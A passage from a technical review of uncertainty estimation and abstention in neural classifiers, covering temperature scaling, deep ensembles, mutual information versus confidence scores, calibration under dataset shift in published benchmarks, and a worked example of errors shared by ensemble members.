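| Five least confident | 60% | 77% | 62% |

The order of the ten photographs has not changed, so every risk in the earlier table, the AURC and the AUROC stay the same. A threshold of 0.67 now selects the same six photographs as 0.88 did before. If the user left the threshold at 0.88, the learner would abstain on all ten.

Temperature scaling can change the order of a single network's confidences, but only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one input's top class leads a single serious rival by 2 in raw score, while another input's top class leads each of 99 rivals by 7. The confidences are 0.88 and 0.92. With $T = 2$ they become 0.73 and 0.25, because the 99 weak rivals together gain a large share of the probability. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved how most of their classifiers ranked inputs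 by confidence, although it tended to harm the ranking for classifiers that needed a temperature above 1.

Rescaling an ensemble's members separately can change the order of images by confidence, even with two classes. If two members give 0.999 and 0.5 on one photograph and both give 0.8 on another, the average is higher for the second. After scaling each member with $T = 2.7$, the averages are 0.71 and 0.63, so the first is now higher. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calibrated each of five networks before computing mutual information, so its score measures disagreement after calibration and may not rank the images as the original outputs would.

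Even a useless model can be well calibrated. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki describe a network whose training on 100 classes collapsed, leaving it with 1% accuracy and about 1% confidence on every input. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.0025, compared with 0.075 for a successful run of the same design. But the collapsed network's uncertainty scores were practically identical for all inputs, so no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

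Calibration and caution can also conflict when data are scarce. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) defines perfect calibration as estimates that equal the true long-run frequencies. In the family of estimates it considers for a coin's chance of heads, only the observed share of heads is right on average for every coin. After a single toss that lands heads, this estimate is 100%, with no uncertainty. Starting from the assumption that every chance of heads is equally likely gives a more cautious two thirds, but that estimate is biased towards one half. The bias disappears as data accumulate, so a calibration test on familiar inputs barely detects it. All six methods tested in the paper were reasonably well calibrated on familiar synthetic data, but none of the neural methods consistently became uncertain on unfamiliar data.

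### Disagreement or total uncertainty

An abstention score should suit the reason for abstaining. Suppose a learner receives 1,000 photographs of three kinds:

| Kind of photograph | Number | Members' predictions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | agree and are confident | 16 |
| Blurred | 100 | agree on 0.5 | 50 |
| Contested | 100 | confident but contradict one another | 50 |

If the learner answers everything, it makes 116 mistakes, an error rate of 11.6%. Total entropy is high for both the blurred and the contested photographs. Abstaining on these 200 leaves 16 mistakes in 800 answers, or 2%. Mutual information is high only for the contested photographs. Abstaining on those 100 reduces the error rate to 7.3%, but further abstentions don't help because the score doesn't separate blurred photographs from clear ones.

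Mutual information becomes the better score if an operator has time to label only 100 photographs. Total entropy gives the blurred and contested photographs the same score, so about half of the 100 chosen would be too blurred for a label to teach the model much. If the operator used mutual information, all 100 would be contested photographs, where a label could settle which rule is right. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same criticism of total entropy as a way to choose examples to label. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) also uses epistemic uncertainty for that task.

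In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) compared the softmax confidence of the averaged prediction with mutual information on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They tested both scores on a deep ensemble and on their own less resource-intensive method, whose members share a pretrained network and differ mainly in a small set of scaling factors. The table gives the accuracy on the images answered.

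| Method and score | Full coverage | 90% | 80% | 70% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, confidence | 85.1% | 90.3% | 94.2% | 97.1% | 0.028 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 85.1% | 89.0% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 0.034 |
| Singular value ensemble, confidence | 85.8% | 90.6% | 94.4% | 96.9% | 0.028 |
| Singular value ensemble, mutual information | 85.8% | 89.4% | 92.6% | 95.1% | 0.035 |

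For each method, the two scores use the same predicted classes, so any difference in accuracy comes from which images are answered. At 80% coverage, the deep ensemble's selective risk is 5.8% with confidence and 7.6% with mutual information. Turkoglu and colleagues attribute this to the effect illustrated above, that mistakes on familiar images come from both kinds of uncertainty and mutual information reflects only one. The results come from a single run, but confidence did better than mutual information for both methods at every coverage below 100%.

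Here, the confidence of the averaged prediction also reflects disagreement, because averaging contradictory predictions lowers the largest probability. Confidence therefore falls when members disagree as well as when the input is ambiguous. The experiment is evidence against using disagreement alone to avoid mistakes, but not against using several members.

It also shows that how disagreement ranks the images matters more than how large the disagreement is. On familiar images, the average mutual information was 0.110 for the deep ensemble and 0.007 for the singular value ensemble, yet ranking images by mutual information gave the two methods nearly the same AURC. A threshold suited to the deep ensemble would make the singular value ensemble answer far too often, but each method could have its own threshold.

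*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) found a larger difference between the scores on text whose labels depend on subjective judgement. It sampled networks with a method related to SGLD, the lower-compute posterior sampler described earlier. Total entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.698, while the epistemic part reached 0.639. For two of the baselines, the epistemic part reached 0.537 and 0.526, barely better than chance, although total entropy scored about 0.68 across the baselines. A large gap is plausible where people disagree about the labels, since more of the uncertainty is then aleatoric.

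In their older tests, Galil and colleagues ran each network 30 times with Monte Carlo dropout and used the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty score. This consistently gave a worse ranking and worse selective performance than the plain softmax confidence of one ordinary prediction from the same network. The score was total entropy, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, so omitting that kind of uncertainty can't explain the poor result. Deep ensembles did better in *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which compared eight algorithms at ImageNet scale. They were one of the two best options for measuring uncertainty about familiar classes.

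The formula for disagreement seems to matter less than the choice between disagreement and total uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), two measures of disagreement, the standard deviation of the members' predictions and their mutual information, ranked inputs almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 for ensembles, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout. At 0.85, the two measures put more than nine in ten pairs of inputs in the same order if there are no ties.

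### Equal risk, different questions

Two learners can have the same selective risk and still abstain on different inputs. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated videos of pairs of vesicles, tiny membrane-bound sacs. The learner had to decide whether a thin neck connected the two vesicles, and some videos did not show enough evidence to tell. The simulator recorded which videos these were, so the researchers could check whether the learner abstained on them.

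Their method trains one next-frame predictor for connected pairs and another for separate pairs, and abstains when both predict the video about equally well. At 80% coverage, its selective risk was 3.80%, against 3.82% for a deep ensemble, but the share of its abstentions that fell on ambiguous videos was 4 percentage points higher. With 200 abstentions in 1,000 videos, that is about eight more abstentions on ambiguous videos.

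Training a separate selector on the simulator's ambiguity labels made a much bigger difference. The share was then 28 points higher for the method based on rival explanations than for an ordinary ensemble, again with almost the same selective risk. But real data rarely have such labels. The ambiguity in these videos also differs from a shortage of training data. More videos of the same kind would not reveal a hidden neck, but a three-dimensional image could, so an operator who can obtain one would still want the learner to refer those cases.

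### Better answers or better abstention

An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network even without abstaining, as it was in the original ImageNet results for deep ensembles. A more accurate predictor generally has a lower risk–coverage curve even if its uncertainty scores are no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, so a lower curve alone is not evidence that disagreement is a good abstention signal.

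Research on language models has the same problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared two ways of making a model abstain. Abstention training teaches the model itself when to decline a question. Selective answering leaves the model unchanged and applies a threshold to a separate confidence score. To compare them at the same coverage $\phi$, the researchers split the selective risk into three terms:

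$$R = \frac{r_0}{\phi} - G_{\text{answer}} - \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,G_{\text{abstain}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{answer}}$ is the number of mistakes that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{abstain}}$ is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model would have got wrong.

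For the ten photographs at 80% coverage, the learner abstains on one right answer and one wrong one, so $G_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5$. The formula then gives a risk of $0.3/0.8 - 0 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, as in the table. If the learner abstained on two mistakes instead of one, $G_{\text{abstain}}$ would rise to 1. If it abstained on the same two photographs but corrected its mistake at 0.95, $G_{\text{answer}}$ would be $1/8$. Either change would halve the risk to 12.5%, but only the first improves the choice of which photographs to abstain on.

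Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a form of abstention training that rewards a right answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. They used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for selective answering with a simple score based on the probability the model gave to its own answer. It was 84.6% with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. Abstention training was thus no better at choosing when to abstain than selective answering with semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, as it corrected more answers than it made wrong, by about 5% of the questions answered.

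The researchers then trained the models for accuracy alone and added an abstention threshold afterwards. When a small classifier estimated correctness from the model's internal activations, average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, although the method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Accuracy training reduced AURC in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, including many in which the ranking became worse. The threshold could also still be adjusted after training, whereas retraining TruthRL with three different abstention rewards changed its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

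The same caution applies to Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki's skin-image results. They compared an ensemble of 50 networks with two evidential networks, which are single networks trained to output a distribution over the class probabilities. The ensemble's score was roughly the variance of its members' predictions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies and image counts.

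| Model | Error rate before abstention | Coverage | Selective risk | Mistakes withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 20.3% | 70% | 10.1% | 65% | 21% |
| Evidential, digamma loss | 24.0% | 63% | 8.7% | 77% | 24% |
| Evidential, exponential | 24.9% | 56% | 8.6% | 81% | 32% |

The ensemble had the highest coverage, and Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki argue that its variance separates right from wrong answers more clearly. But the ensemble also made fewer mistakes before abstaining, so it had fewer to withhold. The digamma network withheld 12 percentage points more of its mistakes than the ensemble did, and only 3 points more of its right answers. This does not show that the evidential score was better, because the models operated at different selective risks, but it makes the ensemble's higher coverage weak evidence for disagreement as a signal.

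A cleaner test would keep one set of answers fixed and change only the score, as the CIFAR-100 comparison did. Rabanser's work suggests that useful scores may not require separately trained networks. His method compares predictions saved at several stages of one training run, and he reports state-of-the-art selective prediction without the compute a deep ensemble needs. Networks from one run disagree less than networks from different seeds, but the singular value ensemble showed that a small amount of disagreement can still rank inputs well.

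### Variation between training runs

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also trained 50 classifiers on a medical dataset, changing only the random initialization, and ranked the inputs for each classifier by a variance score derived from its softmax outputs. At a selective risk of 10%, coverage ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. Depending on the training run, a clinic with 1,000 images to classify would have between 307 and 436 left for a doctor.

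These figures reflect the order of abstention only indirectly, through coverage, and small differences in accuracy between the classifiers could account for some of the range. But the curves differed most at low coverage, where a single confident mistake has a large effect. In the table of ten photographs, the learner can answer only three while keeping selective risk at or below 10%. If the mistake at 0.95 had a confidence of 0.55 instead, the learner could answer six, though its overall accuracy would be the same.

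The order also depends on the method. When the genomics study compared two methods on handwritten digits, the inputs each was most uncertain about overlapped much more than chance would predict, but far from completely. The overlap varied between digits, and varied more when some digits were rarer in training. An average over several networks should depend less on any one seed, but a user who retrains a single network needs to choose its threshold again, even with the same data and training procedure.

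## Benchmarks under dataset shift

Choosing an abstention threshold requires labelled data similar to the data the model will be used on. If the data then change, the user may have no labels for choosing a new threshold. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed to be the first large, rigorous comparison of uncertainty estimates under dataset shift.

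"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared seven methods. Two used a single ordinary network, one with temperature scaling and one without. The others were a deep ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, and two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or mean-field inference only to the last layer.

Ovadia and colleagues mainly tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They altered the test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five intensities. This gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set, in which the original labels were still correct. They also tested rotated and shifted handwritten digits, newsgroup messages, and ad-click data.

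### Expected calibration error

One of their main measures was expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the predictions by confidence into $S$ bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its predictions that are right. If bin $s$ contains $n_s$ of the $N$ predictions, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{n_s}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_s - \mathrm{conf}_s\big| .$$

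For the ten photographs in the previous section, one bin could hold the five most confident answers and another the five least confident. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 16 and 17 percentage points, so the ECE is about 0.17. After temperature scaling, both gaps are about 2 points, and the ECE is 0.02.

The absolute value in the calibration error hides whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) also reports a signed version without the absolute value, which is negative when the model is mostly overconfident. The signed error can be zero for a badly calibrated model if overconfidence in some bins cancels underconfidence in others, as it does for the rescaled photographs. Seligmann and colleagues found that this cancellation rarely matters in practice, because most models err in the same direction on nearly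 all their predictions.

### Calibration on corrupted images

The next table gives quartiles of the ECE that Ovadia and colleagues measured across the corrupted versions of each image dataset. Stronger corruption generally made calibration worse, so the lower quartile roughly represents weak shift and the upper quartile strong shift.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
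|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
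| Last-layer mean-field | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

At the upper quartile on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 29 percentage points, and the ensemble's by 11. The ensemble's advantage was largest under strong shift. At the lower quartile, dropout did slightly better than the ensemble on both datasets, and temperature scaling did better on CIFAR-10.

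Temperature scaling shows why good calibration on test data did not carry over to shifted data. It uses a single temperature chosen on familiar data. Suppose that temperature makes a network's average confidence 70% when it is right 70% of the time. If a shift reduces accuracy to 50% but barely changes the raw scores, the average confidence will still be about 70%. An ensemble can respond to the new inputs because its averaged confidence falls when its members start to disagree.

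Quartiles increase across each row by definition, so the table alone can't show that calibration worsens with shift. Seligmann and colleagues give figures for each shift intensity from their own networks on CIFAR-10, with an ensemble of five members.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Intensity 1 | Intensity 3 | ECE, clean | Intensity 1 | Intensity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.5% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
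| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 90.3% | 83.8% | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 87.2% | 77.7% | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.047 |
| Mean-field inference | 89.8% | 83.9% | 73.5% | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.154 |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened for all four methods. Dropout was the best calibrated on clean images, but at intensity 3 the ensemble's ECE was little more than half of dropout's. Mean-field inference was worse calibrated than the ordinary network here, whereas in the earlier benchmark its median error was half the ordinary network's. The implementations differed a good deal. Ovadia and colleagues applied mean-field inference to only one layer in each block of the network and tuned its starting values carefully.

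### Ensemble size, network width and the exceptions

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that uncertainty estimates consistently got worse as shift increased, whatever the method, and that deep ensembles performed best on most measures. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, did better still, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

An ensemble of ten networks also has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks for CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium to strong shift. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the number of weights, so these networks were still smaller than the ensemble. Abe and colleagues later made a closer comparison, between an ensemble and an equally good wider network.

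The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. Mean-field inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits, but it outperformed the others by a wide margin when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted, and it made far fewer confident mistakes. Most of the methods gave high-confidence answers even to pictures that weren't digits. Ovadia and colleagues warn that rankings on this dataset do not predict rankings elsewhere.

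The advertising data came from the company Criteo. The networks had to predict clicks from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, using 37 million examples. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, the researchers randomly replaced categorical values. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook them once the probability of replacement exceeded 60%. The ensemble's median ECE of 0.100 was no better than the ordinary network's 0.097. Dropout's was lower, at 0.085, and temperature scaling's was higher, at 0.113. Mean-field inference performed poorly throughout because it was hard to train.

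The newsgroup experiment tested abstention more directly. The networks learned to distinguish ten topics and then received messages on ten others, so every available answer was wrong. Only the ensembles' predictions consistently had higher entropy on these messages than on familiar ones. Both last-layer methods made more high-confidence mistakes than the ordinary network.

### What worse uncertainty means for abstention

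We can't tell from a poor ECE whether abstention will still work. The network in the earlier example misclassified 70 of 1,000 familiar photographs, but its threshold let it answer 800 with 16 mistakes, a selective risk of 2%. If the photographs change and the network now misclassifies 200 of every 1,000, whether abstention still works depends on how its confidence changes.

| Confidence on the new photographs | Answers at the old threshold | Mistakes | Selective risk | Could a new threshold restore 2%? |
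|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls along with accuracy | 500 | 10 | 2% | No need |
| Stays high, but still ranks likely mistakes low | 800 | 80 | 10% | Yes, at 50% coverage |
| Stays high, and no longer ranks mistakes | 800 | 160 | 20% | No |

If the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, it answers less often but its answers remain reliable, as a user would want. If confidence stays high but still tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, the old threshold is too permissive, and a few hundred labels from the new photographs would be enough to correct it. If confidence no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones, adjusting the threshold with new labels won't help. The ECE could be equally large in these last two cases, so it doesn't show whether a new threshold would fix the problem.

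Published studies rarely report how one confidence threshold performs on both familiar and shifted data, but Ovadia and colleagues give a related figure for DNA sequences. They trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. Even for the ensemble, which was the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right. A threshold of 0.9 would have limited mistakes to at most 10% of those answers if the model were well calibrated, but the selective risk was above 35%. The exact figure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar sequences in the mixture, because every answer on those is wrong.

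### A 2% risk target in another country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tested abstention in a realistic medical setting. The networks had to decide from a photograph of the retina whether the patient had diabetic retinopathy severe enough to threaten their sight. A clinic could accept the confident diagnoses and refer the other patients to a specialist.

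Band and colleagues trained the networks on 35,126 photographs taken in the United States and tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs came from different patients and equipment and were noticeably noisier. The study used total entropy as the uncertainty score and ensembles with three members. The table gives the error rate on the photographs each method answered, calculated from the published accuracies.

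| Method | US, 100% coverage | 50% | 30% | India, 100% coverage | 50% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Mean-field inference | 14.3% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 15.9% | 7.9% | 7.3% |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 12.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

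Suppose an American clinic using the deep ensemble wants a selective risk of about 2%. It sets the threshold so that the ensemble diagnoses 300 of every 1,000 photographs, with about 6 mistakes. An Indian clinic then adopts the same system. The published figures are for fixed coverage, so they don't show how many Indian photographs would pass the American threshold. If 300 passed, about 30 diagnoses would be wrong; if 500 passed, about 38; and if all 1,000 passed, about 125.

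Adjusting the threshold to any of these three levels would leave the risk at nearly four times the target or more. Raising it can even increase the risk. Between 50% and 30% coverage, the ensemble stops answering 200 photographs, on which it made only about 8 mistakes (about 4%). The 300 it still answers are the ones it is most certain about, yet their error rate is nearly 10%. These figures are imprecise, with standard errors of about one percentage point, but the score has clearly lost much of its ability to rank mistakes below correct answers.

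The ensemble's error rate at full coverage was only 2.8 percentage points higher in India, which gave little indication that its error rate at 30% coverage was almost five times as high. Another common measure, the probability that a network gives a diseased retina a higher score than a healthy one, was better on the Indian photographs, rising from 90.3% to 94.2% for the ensemble. Essentially all the methods exceeded the British National Health Service's standard for automated diagnosis. Band and colleagues point out that a user relying on that measure might wrongly conclude that the system was ready for use.

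Band and colleagues also conclude that, for most methods, referral on the Indian photographs was no better than referring patients at random. This is true of the ordinary network but seems too harsh for the ensemble, which cut its error rate from 12.5% to 7.6% by referring half the patients. The conclusion rests on how well each method ranked diseased retinas above healthy ones in the remaining photographs, and that measure can fall even when the remaining diagnoses become more accurate.

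Mean-field inference had the highest error rates of the five methods on the American photographs, but at 30% coverage on the Indian photographs its error rate was lower than the deep ensemble's. As with the rotated digits, a user who chose by performance on familiar data would have rejected a method that performed better under the shift.

A shift in disease severity did much less harm. Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases, many of which show the same signs more strongly. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks referred more patients to a specialist. Monte Carlo dropout made no mistakes once it had referred about half of them, whereas the ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to do the same. Some methods still missed severe cases with low uncertainty, so those patients would not have been referred.

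### Brain scans and errors after referral

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) extended a collection of industrial datasets that already covered weather forecasts, translation and vehicle movement. It added a task on the power consumption of cargo ships and one on marking damaged tissue in three-dimensional brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. In the brain scan task, a network learns from scans made in four cities in France and the Netherlands. The shifted scans come from Ljubljana and Lausanne, where the scanners and the experts marking the damage were different.

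Malinin and colleagues mix familiar and shifted cases in the evaluation, because a model in use would receive both without any marker to distinguish them. They measure abstention with an error-retention curve, which replaces the most uncertain predictions with correct answers, as if an infallible expert had handled every referral, and counts the errors left in the whole dataset. With coverage $\phi$ and selective risk $R$, the remaining error rate is $\phi R$. For the ten photographs in the previous section, reducing coverage from 70% to 40% raised the selective risk from 14% to 25%, but the remaining error rate stayed at 10% because the same single mistake was still accepted. The curve suits a hospital responsible for all its patients, while selective risk better reflects the chance of error for a patient who receives an automated answer.

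The baseline methods included ensembles of five networks and Monte Carlo dropout. On scans from a new location, the overlap between the predicted and actual damage fell by more than 10%. A newer network design improved the overlap by about 2%, but its overlap fell about as much under shift. Using dropout to estimate uncertainty severely reduced the older design's accuracy.

### Weather and unusual objects on the road

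Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, studied shifts that a self-driving car might encounter. Their networks classified objects cropped from American street scenes into seven classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. The shifted images included German streets, Canadian snow, simulated rain and fog, and unusual members of these classes, such as concrete mixers and people sitting down. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE for the most robust of their three network designs. The ensemble had five members, and dropout used 20 predictions per image.

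| Images | Ordinary network | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.8%, 0.011 | 96.1%, 0.011 | 95.4%, 0.008 |
| Real snow and rain | 92.8%, 0.010 | 95.7%, 0.008 | 93.6%, 0.015 |
| Unusual objects | 89.5%, 0.057 | 91.3%, 0.044 | 85.4%, 0.067 |
| Heavy fog | 83.0%, 0.033 | 84.2%, 0.024 | 81.6%, 0.035 |
| Heavy rain | 72.9%, 0.032 | 77.5%, 0.013 | 69.7%, 0.028 |

The ensemble was the most accurate method in every row. In heavy rain its accuracy fell by almost 19 percentage points while its ECE hardly changed, which means its confidence fell by roughly the same amount. In this favourable case, keeping a confidence threshold set before the shift lowers coverage but leaves the risk about the same. About 1,900 of the networks' roughly 25,000 training images showed rain, so they had some preparation for these conditions.

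With unusual objects, accuracy fell moderately, but calibration was worse than in any of the weather conditions. A plausible reason is that rain hides details and makes the image ambiguous to each network, whereas a concrete mixer in clear weather provides plenty of detail to support a confident wrong answer. The drop in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the confidence estimates have deteriorated.

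The networks also had to draw a box around each object. Ensembles usually placed the boxes more accurately, but dropout gave better uncertainty estimates in every condition except heavy rain. The test left out part of the deep ensemble method for such tasks, because the networks learned to minimise the error in the box's position and did not predict a variance. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore came only from the spread of its members' predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that this simpler version worked less well than their full method.

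Diet and colleagues found that dropout after the feature-extraction layers worked well for classification under most shifts, and that dropout before the output layer could help with unusual objects. In Ovadia and colleagues' published tables, last-layer dropout was worse calibrated under shift than full dropout. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the median calibration error was 0.136 for last-layer dropout and 0.034 for full dropout. Diet and colleagues cite Ovadia and colleagues as having found the opposite.

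### Softmax confidence as a competitor

Calibration benchmarks usually compare whole methods, so they don't show whether disagreement itself helps find mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) ranks scores by how well they detect a classifier's failures on familiar and shifted images. Some of the scores are different summaries of the same dropout predictions, so readers can separate the effect of disagreement from that of averaging.

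The benchmark has seven tests of convolutional networks on three of its datasets, which include camera-trap photographs of wild animals and tissue images from several hospitals. Monte Carlo dropout's averaged softmax confidence ranked above its mutual information in all seven. The softmax confidence of a single ordinary prediction ranked above mutual information in four, equal to it in one and below it in two.

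The ordinary softmax score seldom ranked near the top in these comparisons, but none of the dropout scores beat it on every test. On the tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, it ranked second, while the averaged confidence ranked fifth and mutual information ninth. The ranks don't show how large the differences were, but they suggest that confidence is a better abstention score than mutual information under several kinds of shift, as it was on familiar images.

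### Pretrained networks

Most of these experiments trained networks for a single task. Engineers now often fine-tune instead, which means taking a network that has already learned from a large general dataset and adjusting it to the task. Seligmann and colleagues tested fine-tuned networks on five tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Three used images: animals photographed by cameras in new places, satellite pictures from later years, and cells from new laboratory batches. The two text tasks were detecting toxic comments and predicting new reviewers' star ratings. In a sixth task, networks trained from scratch estimated wealth from satellite pictures.

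Ensembles of fine-tuned image networks were more accurate and better calibrated than single models by a wide margin, even though all the members started from the same pretrained weights and only their last layers were initialised differently. Using ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks gave only a small further improvement.

Ensembles were usually less confident than single models, and they tended to become underconfident when the single models were already well calibrated. With a fixed confidence threshold, underconfidence lowers coverage but doesn't let through more mistakes, so it does less harm than overconfidence where mistakes are serious.

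On the two text tasks, ensembles had almost no benefit. All the models were versions of DistilBERT, a small transformer language model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they all reached the same solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because ensembles of the image networks worked even though those networks also shared a starting point. The architecture or the tasks may matter too, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that the failure may be limited to DistilBERT.

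Mean-field inference on the last layer gave the highest accuracy on both text tasks, but it did not improve calibration and was significantly more overconfident than an ordinary model on the reviews. On the toxic-comment task, an ordinary model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 32 percentage points (a signed error of −0.32) for comments mentioning the demographic group on which it was least accurate. A threshold chosen on all comments could therefore give a low overall risk but a very high risk for that group.

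A better approximation to the Bayesian posterior did not guarantee better performance. Seligmann and colleagues compared their methods with the near-exact posterior samples from Izmailov and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10. At the lowest intensity of corruption, an ensemble of one type of variational network came closest to the posterior's predictions, but it classified 84.5% of the images correctly, compared with 90.3% for the deep ensemble. The near-exact posterior itself performed poorly on corrupted images, which makes this result less surprising.

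Changing the network is sometimes the best response to a shift. On tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals, much of the loss in accuracy came from batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network using averages from the training data. When Seligmann and colleagues used averages from the new images instead, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals disappeared. If the original network had abstained on those images, doctors would have had to review many cases that the adjusted network could have classified correctly.

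Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles highly, but they also put several single networks in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These networks compute how far their internal features for an input are from those for the training data, and they need only one forward pass. This is consistent with Mucsányi and colleagues' results for a similar distance score.

The warning that good calibration on test data may not persist under dataset shift has proved correct for pretrained networks. Ensembles have kept their advantage with fine-tuned image networks but not with DistilBERT, a very small language model by current standards. None of these benchmarks tested ensembles of large language models, for which training even five separate copies would be extremely expensive. Ensembles whose members share most of their pretrained weights, such as Turkoglu and colleagues' singular value ensemble,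 would cost less.

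## Errors that all members share

An ensemble can be confidently wrong only if most of its members make the same mistake. The members of a deep ensemble have the same design and the same training data, and training steers them towards the same simple features. When two rules fit the data but one is much easier to learn, every member may learn the easier one, whatever its random seed.

### Two cues and five members

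Suppose a hospital trains a network to tell two medicines apart from photographs of pills. In the training photographs, every pill of medicine A is red and round, and every pill of medicine B is blue and oval. The network could classify all of them correctly by colour alone or by shape alone. The manufacturer of B then changes its dye, and the network receives a photograph of a red oval pill.

A linear model shows how training determines which cue the model relies on. Let a red round pill (A) be the input (3, 1) with target output 1, and a blue oval pill (B) be the input (−3, −1) with target output −1. The first number represents colour and the second represents shape. Colour has the larger magnitude because it is easier to extract from a photograph. Any weights with $3w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit the data perfectly, including (1/3, 0), which uses only colour, and (0, 1), which uses only shape. For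 a red oval pill, (3, −1), the colour-only weights give 1 and the shape-only weights give −1.

Gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction of the training inputs, so the colour weight moves three times as far as the shape weight. If both weights start at zero, they end at (0.3, 0.1), which gives the red oval pill a score of 0.8. If they start at $(u, v)$, the score is $0.8 + 0.6u - 1.8v$. The table shows five members whose starting weights have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

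| Member | Starting weights | Trained weights | Red round pill | Red oval pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, −0.05) | (0.325, 0.025) | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | (−0.05, 0.10) | (0.265, 0.205) | 1 | 0.59 |
| 3 | (0, 0.05) | (0.285, 0.145) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | (−0.10, −0.10) | (0.320, 0.040) | 1 | 0.92 |
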